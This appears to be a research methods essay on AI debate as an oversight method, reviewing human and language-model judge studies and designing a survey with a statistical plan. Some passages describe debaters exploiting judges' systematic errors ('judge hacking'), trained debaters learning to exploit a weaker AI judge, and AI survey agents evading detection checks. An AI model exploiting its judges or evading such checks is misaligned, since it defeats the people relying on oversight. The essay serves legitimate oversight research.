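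To look for such effects in people, researchers have to find out what each person believes before the arguments begin.

### Corrections and harmful reversals

In a before-and-after survey, people give a verdict, read the arguments and give a verdict again. A correction is a change from a wrong verdict to a right one, and a harmful reversal is a change from right to wrong. People who give the same verdict twice do not affect the gain:

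gain = (corrections − harmful reversals) / number of people

Here are two invented surveys of 100 people. In both, 50 people are right before reading the arguments and 60 are right afterwards.

| | Corrections | Harmful reversals | Gain, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people change | 12 | 2 | +10 | 0.01 |
| Many people change | 30 | 20 | +10 | 0.20 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which considers only the people who changed their verdict. If the arguments favoured neither answer, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a harmful reversal, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses split 12 to 2 or more unevenly about 1% of the time, while fifty tosses split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about 20% of the time. With larger counts, researchers often use an approximation:

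χ² = (corrections − harmful reversals)² / (corrections + harmful reversals)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. The two surveys give 7.1 and 2.0, so only the first is good evidence of a gain. The second also shows that the arguments misled 20 of the 50 people who had been right.

McNemar's test doesn't show whether the arguments changed people's verdicts or people reconsidered on their own. Splitting people by their first verdict doesn't solve this, because those who start wrong can only stay wrong or improve, even if they answer at random the second time. Researchers need to compare these people's rate of correction with another group's, or sort people by their answers to a separate question about their beliefs.

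### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* screened 650 people and selected 68 to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The claims came from a set of 121 whose answers experts had checked against scientific articles. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim or one acted as a consultant. The models had reference sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds.

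People's general beliefs often don't tell them whether a specific claim is true. Someone who trusts masks, for example, may not know whether cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. The two groups did in fact start almost level. The table shows percentages of all sessions. The figures for corrections and harmful reversals among sceptical judges are inferred from the counts in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

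| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Corrections | Harmful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | 15.5 | 8.6 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 56.0 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 | 17.6 | 10.6 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 | 19.9 | 14.9 |

Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Corrections were equally common under both procedures, so the whole advantage came from fewer harmful reversals under debate. Sceptical judges ended 4.7 points more accurate with debate, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). In a model that allowed for each person judging several claims, the difference in debate's advantage between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

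Consultants did the most harm when they disputed a correct verdict. Judges then kept that verdict only 49% of the time, or 40% if they held mainstream beliefs. When consultants disputed a wrong verdict, judges changed it 75% of the time. Because consultants were wrong about half the time, the harm cancelled out the benefit.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. The researchers scored confidence as positive when a verdict was right and negative when it was wrong. Debate raised this score by 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 points for sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered it by 12.6 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 6.9 points for sceptical judges, though that rise could be due to chance.

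They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the result, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after consultancy. People were especially overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%.

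In the later version of the study, which added human judgments of climate claims, debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so the 4-point figure presumably comes from the climate claims.

### Models with matching personas

The researchers then asked whether a model could stand in for each human judge. They gave GPT-4o a persona with the judge's age, gender, education, type of location, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With a persona, GPT-4o was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%.

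The personas made the model more accurate but did not make its verdicts on debates more like people's. It agreed with the human judge 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. If the accuracy figures come from the same debates, error consistency (κ), which corrects agreement for accuracy as described earlier, was about 0.12 with personas and 0.24 without. By this estimate, the model shared fewer of people's mistakes when it had their demographic details and beliefs.

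In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. A researcher who tested personas only in consultancy might wrongly conclude that they also make a model a better substitute for people in debates.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

People often have firm opinions about COVID-19, and many have read about it. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological developments on which they expected people's beliefs to be weak, including mirror life, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after excluding those from people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

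Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used the answers to keep roughly equal numbers of people with correct and false general beliefs. Each person then gave a verdict on a more specific pair of statements, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and gave another verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of up to 100 words.

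The table shows the results for people who judged alone.

| Procedure | General belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

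Debate produced 19 corrections and 4 harmful reversals, while consultancy produced 16 corrections and 18 harmful reversals. McNemar's test gives p = 0.003 for debate alone, and Carro and colleagues report p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests they ran.

Debate seems to have helped people with false general beliefs most, but mainly because more of them gave a wrong first verdict. It corrected about a third of the wrong first verdicts in both groups (13 of 36 among people with false general beliefs and 6 of 18 among people with correct ones). Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

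The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside experts checked them. One supposedly false statement is that the United States supported research into supersonic airliners in the 1970s, then changed its priorities after deciding that the airliners were not viable. The government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971, so this statement is partly true.

An unusual rule also required each debater's arguments to agree with the general statement on their side. The debater defending the false account of American policy therefore had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which anyone who has heard of Concorde can reject. A debater free to cite the cancelled American programme might have been much more convincing, so the rule may have made debate look more effective.

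Verdicts given with more confidence after the debate were more often right. Of the verdicts people gave alone or before a discussion with others, 61.3% were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and to 75.0% for those with at least 85. But only 27.6% of verdicts met the threshold of 85, so a supervisor who used it would need another way to decide nearly three-quarters of cases.

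Another 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a technology and then answered a question about another. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flight, they might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the new one afterwards. Carro and colleagues take the similarity between 58.4% and 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the 95% interval for the new question runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. One of the two questions may also have been easier than the other.

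### How much was regression toward 50%

People who read debates started ten points below those in the consultancy group. If their low starting accuracy was partly bad luck, it would probably have risen even without the debates. For example, if everyone guessed at random both times, a group that got 41.3% right the first time should average 50% the second time. That rise of almost nine points is more than half of the reported gain.

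Of the 92 people, 54 started wrong and 38 started right, so random new guesses would produce more corrections than harmful reversals. McNemar's test does not account for this. Among 23 changes, random guessing would produce 13 or 14 corrections on average and 19 or more about 1.4% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Better evidence comes from the two groups, 232 people in total, who read a debate and gave a second verdict before discussing it with others. Their first verdicts were correct 51.3% of the time, so regression toward 50% would have lowered their accuracy slightly. Instead, it rose to 59.1%, as 39 people changed a wrong verdict to a correct one and 21 did the reverse (p = 0.03, before adjustment for multiple tests). This gain of about eight points is a more cautious estimate than the headline figure of sixteen.

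The evidence that debate was better than consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate (53 of 92 people) and 48.8% with consultancy (39 of 80). The difference is 8.9 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +24. Only one group improved significantly, but that does not show that debate worked better than consultancy.

For both studies, the table compares people who gave the same kind of first verdict, which largely removes the problem of unequal starting accuracy.

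| Study | Procedure | Wrong first verdicts corrected | Right first verdicts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar topics, 2026 | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar topics, 2026 | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong verdicts than consultancy in either study, but fewer people abandoned right verdicts with debate. In the 2026 study, 4 of 38 people did so with debate and 18 of 41 with consultancy, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). If half the people in each group had started with the right verdict, that study's rates of correcting wrong verdicts and abandoning right ones would give a final accuracy of 62% with debate and 49% with consultancy. The 95% interval for this 14-point difference is from just above zero to 27 points. The comparison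 favours debate, but it was not planned in advance and the groups were small.

This pattern matters for supervising more capable AI systems because people may start out wrong about most difficult questions. At the rates in the COVID-19 study, debate would beat consultancy by about 12 points if 80% of people started out right, but by only 2 or 3 points if 20% did. The rates could well differ on harder questions, but a survey in which half the people start out right may overstate debate's advantage on them.

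### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were 19.4 points and statistically significant.

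These groups were assembled in the analysis from verdicts in the experiments already described, and their members never met. The result therefore does not independently confirm that debate helps. Individual accuracy rose by about 13 points, since 43 of the 216 people switched from a wrong verdict to a right one and 15 did the reverse. Condorcet's formula accounts for the rest of the groups' gain. If individual accuracy rose from 46% to 59%, the accuracy of a majority vote among three independent judges would rise from 44% to 63%.

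Weighting by confidence made two more groups correct both before and after the debate. This raised final accuracy by 2.8 points but did not increase the gain in accuracy from before the debate to after it.

Some people discussed the debate in an online chat, in groups of two to four with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Seven people abandoned a right verdict during the discussion, and six corrected a wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

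In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, while confidence rose by five points. Consultancy had also raised average confidence, from 57.4 to 73.4, without making people more accurate. In this study, more confident verdicts after a debate were more likely to be right, but an increase in confidence did not show that a procedure had improved accuracy.

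### Language models as judges

AI models responded to the same collection of debates much less consistently. The table shows their accuracy before and after debate when they were assigned no belief, a correct belief or a false belief.

| Model | No assigned belief | Correct belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
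| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. But every model in the table was much more accurate than the people, who reached 57.6% accuracy. Debate helped people more, partly because the models already answered most questions correctly and had less room to improve. The results do not show that people judge debates better than these models.

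The assigned beliefs are also a poor imitation of human ones. Carro and colleagues told each model to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if the debate offered strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting. A model that sticks to a false belief may be following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

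Smaller models' accuracy depended heavily on which argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% before debate to 47.5% after it, mainly because of debates in which the correct side came second. A survey that used such a model in place of people would mostly measure the effect of order.

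Results on other tasks are mixed too. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions, using AI judges on code and reasoning problems. Debate did worse in 11 conditions, equally well in 4 and better in 1. They compared the two procedures using McNemar's test, which works when the same items appear under both. A "change" here is an item the judge gets right under one procedure and wrong under the other.

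### Systematic errors and juries

A judge's average accuracy may matter less if a debater can choose which claims to attack. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. A debater who can predict a judge's mistakes can steer the debate towards a claim the judge is likely to get wrong, which isn't possible if the mistakes are random. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury whose members have different weaknesses might reduce this risk.

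Suppose a judge reliably misjudges 10% of claims and an agent can choose among 20 claims to argue about. The chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Now suppose three judges each misjudge 10% of claims, but their errors are independent. A majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of claims, and the agent's chance of finding one falls to 43%. If all three judges misjudge the same claims, the chance stays at 88%. Even the panel with independent errors is much easier to exploit than one would expect from its 97.2% average accuracy.

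The experiments with people show a sign of this problem. In the groups of three where most members held a false general belief, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. Debate helped, but voting could not correct an error that most of the group still shared.

Carro and colleagues tested varied juries using only AI models as judges. When seven judges using a random mix of five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up correct verdicts more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%), but the pattern was reversed in varied panels. Judges in the varied panels were also assigned different personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from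 the effect of mixing personas.

In all these tests, the debaters argued for fixed statements and did not know what the judges believed, so they had little opportunity to look for the judges' weaknesses. Training can give debaters that opportunity. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters learned from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

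## A survey that meets these objections

A researcher could redesign the 2020 quiz to test whether R2D2's arguments help people judge correctly. R2D2 can produce arguments for its whole test set in an hour or two. The version below has five conditions, 100 statements and 200 people, each of whom judges 20 statements.

### Five conditions

| Condition | What people see with the statement |
|---|---|
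| Statement only | Nothing else |
| Both sides | Three facts from each agent |
| Correct side only | Three facts from the agent arguing for the correct answer, plus three irrelevant facts |
| Wrong side only | Three facts from the agent arguing for the wrong answer, plus three irrelevant facts |
| Irrelevant facts | Six facts about the same person that have no bearing on the statement |

People who read six facts spend longer on the question and may recognise the celebrity, even if the facts are irrelevant to the statement. For example, Person 4, the Austrian director, directed *High Noon*, in which Grace Kelly performed. This does not suggest that he was Austrian, but a film enthusiast could work out that he is Fred Zinnemann. If people do no better with both sides' arguments than with six irrelevant facts, R2D2's choice of facts has not helped them. Adding irrelevant facts to the one-sided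 lists brings those to six as well, so length cannot explain a difference between the lists.

All participants read the same instructions, which explain that a program picked the facts and that some may support the wrong answer. As in 2020, participants can't see which side a fact came from. The software shuffles each list separately for each participant. Participants have no prior beliefs about an unnamed person, so they don't need to give a verdict before seeing the facts, unlike in a survey on a contested topic.

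To rotate the statements through the conditions, the researcher divides them into five sets of 20 and the people into five groups of 40.

| Group | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Statement only | Both sides | Correct side | Wrong side | Irrelevant facts |
| B | Both sides | Correct side | Wrong side | Irrelevant facts | Statement only |
| C | Correct side | Wrong side | Irrelevant facts | Statement only | Both sides |
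| D | Wrong side | Irrelevant facts | Statement only | Both sides | Correct side |
| E | Irrelevant facts | Statement only | Both sides | Correct side | Wrong side |

Each column contains all five conditions, so every statement appears in every condition. Each person judges four statements from every set, in random order, and never sees a statement twice. Difficult statements and careless respondents therefore lower accuracy in all five conditions alike. Eight people judge each statement in each condition, for a total of 4,000 verdicts.

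The disadvantage is that one list may affect how people read the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 study by giving each person a single debate, but collecting 4,000 verdicts that way would require 4,000 people. The researcher can limit the problem by waiting until the end to tell respondents whether they were right, so that nobody starts to distrust the lists after finding out that one misled them.

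### Choosing the statements

Half of the statements should be true and half false, but that alone does not stop people from guessing well. Before the survey, the researcher shows a larger pool of statements, without any facts, to about 50 other people and records how many accept each one. If 20% of them accept the false statement that someone is a Calvinist, the researcher pairs it with a true statement that about 20% also accept. People who go only by how common an attribute is will then be right about 80% of the time on the false statement and 20% on the true one, or 50% on average. These early figures are rough, so the study must take its baseline from its own statement-only condition. The same 50 people can check the irrelevant facts by saying whether each one makes the statement more likely, less likely or neither.

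*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has a useful checklist for the rest. Its researchers had GPT-4o screen claims against six criteria, then made the final selection by hand. Among other things, they wanted false claims that sounded plausible, facts that reliable sources could confirm, wording that did not give the answer away, and answers that would not change over time.

To test whether people share the automated judge's mistakes, the survey needs many statements that the judge gets wrong. At 75% accuracy, the judge should make about 50 mistakes on 200 candidate statements. The researcher would run it on several hundred to find 25 true statements that it rejects and 25 false ones that it accepts, then add 25 true and 25 false statements that it judges correctly. Each set of 20 contains five statements of each of these four kinds, and each person judges one of each kind in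 every condition.

The judge gets half the statements in this survey wrong, compared with a quarter of those in the test set. To estimate accuracy on the test set, the researcher therefore gives the statements the judge gets right three times the weight of those it gets wrong.

Selecting the judge's apparent mistakes also selects errors in the answer key. If 2% of 1,000 candidates have the wrong answer recorded, the judge will be right about roughly 15 of those 20, and each will look like a mistake. The judge will really be wrong about roughly 245 of the other 980. Faulty answers therefore make up 2% of all candidates but about 6% of the apparent mistakes, so someone needs to check every apparent mistake by hand.

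### How many statements and how many people

Suppose that people are right 60% of the time with irrelevant facts and 70% with both sides' arguments. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent verdicts needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The term in brackets measures how much individual verdicts vary. Because the difference is squared, detecting a five-point rise instead of a ten-point one would take about four times as many verdicts.

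Verdicts on the same statement are not independent, so the researcher multiplies 353 by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of verdicts per statement in each condition. Rotation makes ρ smaller because every statement appears in every condition, so differences in difficulty between statements no longer matter. The remaining ρ reflects only how much the effect of the arguments varies from one statement to another. If ρ were 0.05, this effect would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. With an average gain of 10 points, the arguments would then mislead people on about a quarter of the statements.

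| Statements | Verdicts per statement in each condition | Verdicts in each condition | People, if each judges 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough | – | – |
| 20 | 143 | 2,860 | 715 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 150 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 125 |

Using 40 statements instead of 20 reduces the number of people needed by 565. Ten statements are never enough because, however many people judge them, their verdicts contain at most as much information as 10/0.05 = 200 independent verdicts. If each condition used different statements, ρ would also have to include variation in the statements' general difficulty. With ρ at 0.2, the survey would need at least 71 statements in each condition.

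The planned survey has 800 verdicts in each condition. Weighting the statements reduces precision, so 100 weighted statements give about as much information as 80 unweighted ones, but the power to detect a ten-point gain is still about 90%. The 95% interval for a difference between two conditions would extend about 6 points on either side of the estimate. These estimates all depend on the assumed ρ, which a pilot can estimate only roughly.

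The power calculation also has to cover the comparison that matters. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized difference in how their five procedures affected people with correct and false general beliefs. They had 507, but only 92 of these judged alone and gave their final verdict on the question the debate had covered, and 80 took part in a consultancy. If the true rates in those two groups were 60% and 70%, the difference would be statistically significant in little more than a quarter of studies this size.

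### The statistical model

The researcher can analyse all 4,000 verdicts together with a logistic mixed model. It describes the log-odds that person i judges statement j correctly in condition k:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β(k) + u(i) + w(i,k) + s(j) + t(j,k)

- α is the log-odds for an average person and an average statement in the statement-only condition.
- β(k) is the average effect of condition k compared with the statement alone. Going from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds.
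- u(i) is how good person i is at this task in general.
- w(i,k) is how much more or less than average condition k helps person i.
- s(j) is how easy statement j is in general.
- t(j,k) is how much more or less than average condition k helps people judge statement j. It would be strongly negative for both sides' arguments about Margaret Thatcher's religion.

The last four terms are random effects, which means the model treats the people and statements as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Psychologists have long done this for people, but often not for the material those people see. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing a few words and drawing conclusions about words in general. If an analysis treats the words as fixed, its conclusions apply only to those words, however many people read them.

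Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the criticism to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In one of their examples, researchers measure attitudes to racial groups by showing photographs of particular people. A different set of photographs might give a different result, yet analyses seldom allow for this. Their *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017) covers study design and statistical power.

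The models in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* have a random effect for people but none for claims, so the results may be less certain than they appear when applied to other claims about COVID-19. Leaving out t(j,k) would make the intervals about 14% too narrow in the planned survey, and about 44% too narrow in a survey with only ten statements and 44 verdicts on each in every condition.

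w(i,k) may be hard to estimate, since each person gives only four verdicts in each condition. The researcher should decide in advance to drop that term first if estimation fails, and to keep t(j,k). Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researcher should convert the results into percentages by averaging the model's predictions over people and weighted statements.

### Confidence and pay

After each verdict, the researcher should ask, "How likely is it that your answer is right?", with answers on a scale from 50% to 100%. A percentage is more useful than the four levels of confidence in the 2020 quiz because the researcher can compare it with how often people are right.

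The Brier score for one verdict is (p − 1)² if the verdict is right and p² if it is wrong, where p is the stated probability. Lower is better. If the person really believes that the chance of being right is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Respondents get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting their true confidence. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

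The choice of confidence scale affects the score. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had judges rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and treated the ratings as probabilities. But someone guessing between two answers might report a confidence of 0, despite having a 50% chance of being right. That person would score 0.5 on average, twice as bad as someone who guesses and reports 50%. The score also needs a baseline, as accuracy does. In the same study, debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

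Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to read carefully. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 people that raffled two $100 gift cards among those who answered correctly. If everyone had qualified, each entry would have been worth only about 40 cents. For the planned survey, the software could pick one of each person's verdicts at random and pay a $2 bonus with a probability of 1 minus that verdict's Brier score. Most people do not need to know the formula, only that honest answers give them the best chance of the bonus.

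At $16 an hour, the rate in the COVID-19 study, each person would earn about $5.30 for 20 minutes of work, plus an average bonus of $1.60. The survey would recruit 225 people to allow for exclusions and would cost about $2,100, including a platform fee of one third of these payments.

### Rules to fix in advance

Five conditions allow ten comparisons between pairs. Even if none of the conditions had any effect, at least one comparison would reach p < 0.05 more than a quarter of the time. The researcher should therefore preregister the survey, which means publishing a plan before collecting data. The plan should specify two main comparisons, which test the condition with both sides' arguments against irrelevant facts and against the statement alone. The arguments count as informative only if both comparisons show a gain.

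For the other comparisons, the plan could use Holm's method, as Carro and colleagues did. With eight tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

The plan should also state criteria for excluding participants that do not depend on whether their verdicts were right. Excluding a whole person is safer than excluding single verdicts because it affects all five conditions equally. Dropping single verdicts given in under five seconds, for example, would remove many careful ones from the statement-only condition, where there is almost nothing to read. The researcher should replace each excluded person with someone else in the same group and report the results with and without exclusions.

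The way judges are selected can also distort a comparison. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, all 68 judges took part in consultancies, but the researchers invited only 51 back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges' first verdicts were only slightly more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies. Still, judges chosen this way might have gained more from any procedure, so part of debate's advantage could come from the selection.

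The researcher should ask participants whether they recognised each celebrity, but keep the verdicts of those who did in the main analysis. Some lists make a celebrity easier to recognise than others, so removing these verdicts would leave different mixes of people and statements in each condition.

### Respondents who use AI

A respondent who pastes the facts about Person 4 into a chatbot will soon learn that he is Zinnemann. People who see only the statement can't do this, because it names no one. Cheating would therefore raise accuracy mainly among people who see facts, and the increase would look like a gain from the arguments. If 5% of people cheated and were always right, while the rest were right 60% of the time, accuracy would rise to 62%. Comparing people who see the arguments with people who see irrelevant facts removes much of this error, because both groups can look up the facts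 they see.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of the 712,930 submissions they had made to studies on the site. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. The true figure could be higher, because most of the users also used other AI services and the researchers did not have those histories. But weekly ChatGPT users probably cheat with it more than other participants do.

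They found that about half of the assisted submissions used AI for choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's check for AI-written text does not cover such answers, which include those on a true-or-false quiz. They also found that AI use was more common in studies that paid more, which is a reason to keep the quiz bonus small. Threatening to withhold payment may not deter anyone, because every participant got paid in the 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision had been made.

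The choice of platform makes a large difference to how many participants seem to use AI. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI in the written answers. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They suspected none of the 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked not to use AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the data. They could not confirm who had used AI, and relied heavily on text that people pasted into their answers. People answer the quiz only by clicking, which leaves no pasted text to check, so its software should record when they copy the facts or switch to another tab.

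AI agents that complete surveys without human involvement are a separate problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded standard checks. That does not show how many such agents are taking surveys. According to Sehgal and colleagues, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that agents made up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by contrast, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

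Prolific introduced a check for AI agents in February 2026 that covers every question. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the company, told Retraction Watch that it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that sells the check, and the 125 AI surveys came from only five kinds of agent. New agents may be harder to catch.

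The researcher can add a separate screening stage, as *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The researcher recruits widely for a short first survey, and only people who give high-quality responses can take the main one. The first survey could include a video question like the one described in *Generative Gap Filling*, which 98% of people on Prolific but only 17% of AI agents passed. Since a few people account for most AI use, screening out even a small number could help a lot. The drawback is that the judges will be more attentive than the general public.

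### Which results permit which claims

The table shows invented results, in percent. The gain is the "both sides" result minus the "irrelevant facts" result, given with its 95% interval. Under the plan, ten percentage points is the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

| Statement only | Irrelevant facts | Correct side only | Wrong side only | Both sides | Gain, in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
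| 50 | 58 | 78 | 50 | 70 | +12 (6 to 18) | Informative |
| 50 | 58 | 76 | 38 | 58 | 0 (−6 to 6) | Persuasive only |
| 50 | 58 | 62 | 25 | 40 | −18 (−24 to −12) | Harmful |
| 50 | 58 | 72 | 45 | 63 | +5 (−1 to 11) | Undecided |

Arguments are informative if people who read both sides are clearly more accurate than those in either control condition, and harmful if they are clearly less accurate than both control groups. Arguments are "persuasive only" if each side's facts move verdicts towards that side and the interval for the gain in accuracy includes zero but rules out a change of ten points or more in either direction. A non-significant result alone does not meet this standard, as the last row shows. Every other pattern of results is undecided.

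In the second row, people do eight points better with both sides than with the statement alone. A researcher with only that control would have concluded that the arguments were informative, even though irrelevant facts helped just as much. In the first row, people who see one-sided lists average 64% accuracy, which is above both controls, so these lists also have a positive net gain. If that average were below both controls, the arguments would help people who hear both sides but harm those who hear only one.

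Even a clear gain would be evidence only about R2D2, whose agents cannot lie or answer each other. The same five conditions would work for debates between language models, but agents would have to write the one-sided texts without an opponent, because one side of a debate is full of replies to arguments the reader has not seen.

The result also might not carry over to more capable agents. A researcher could repeat the survey with weaker and stronger agents to see whether the gain grows or shrinks as they improve. But even if it grows across every available agent, it could disappear with a new one that finds better arguments for wrong answers, or that has learned from thousands of earlier verdicts which mistakes people make.
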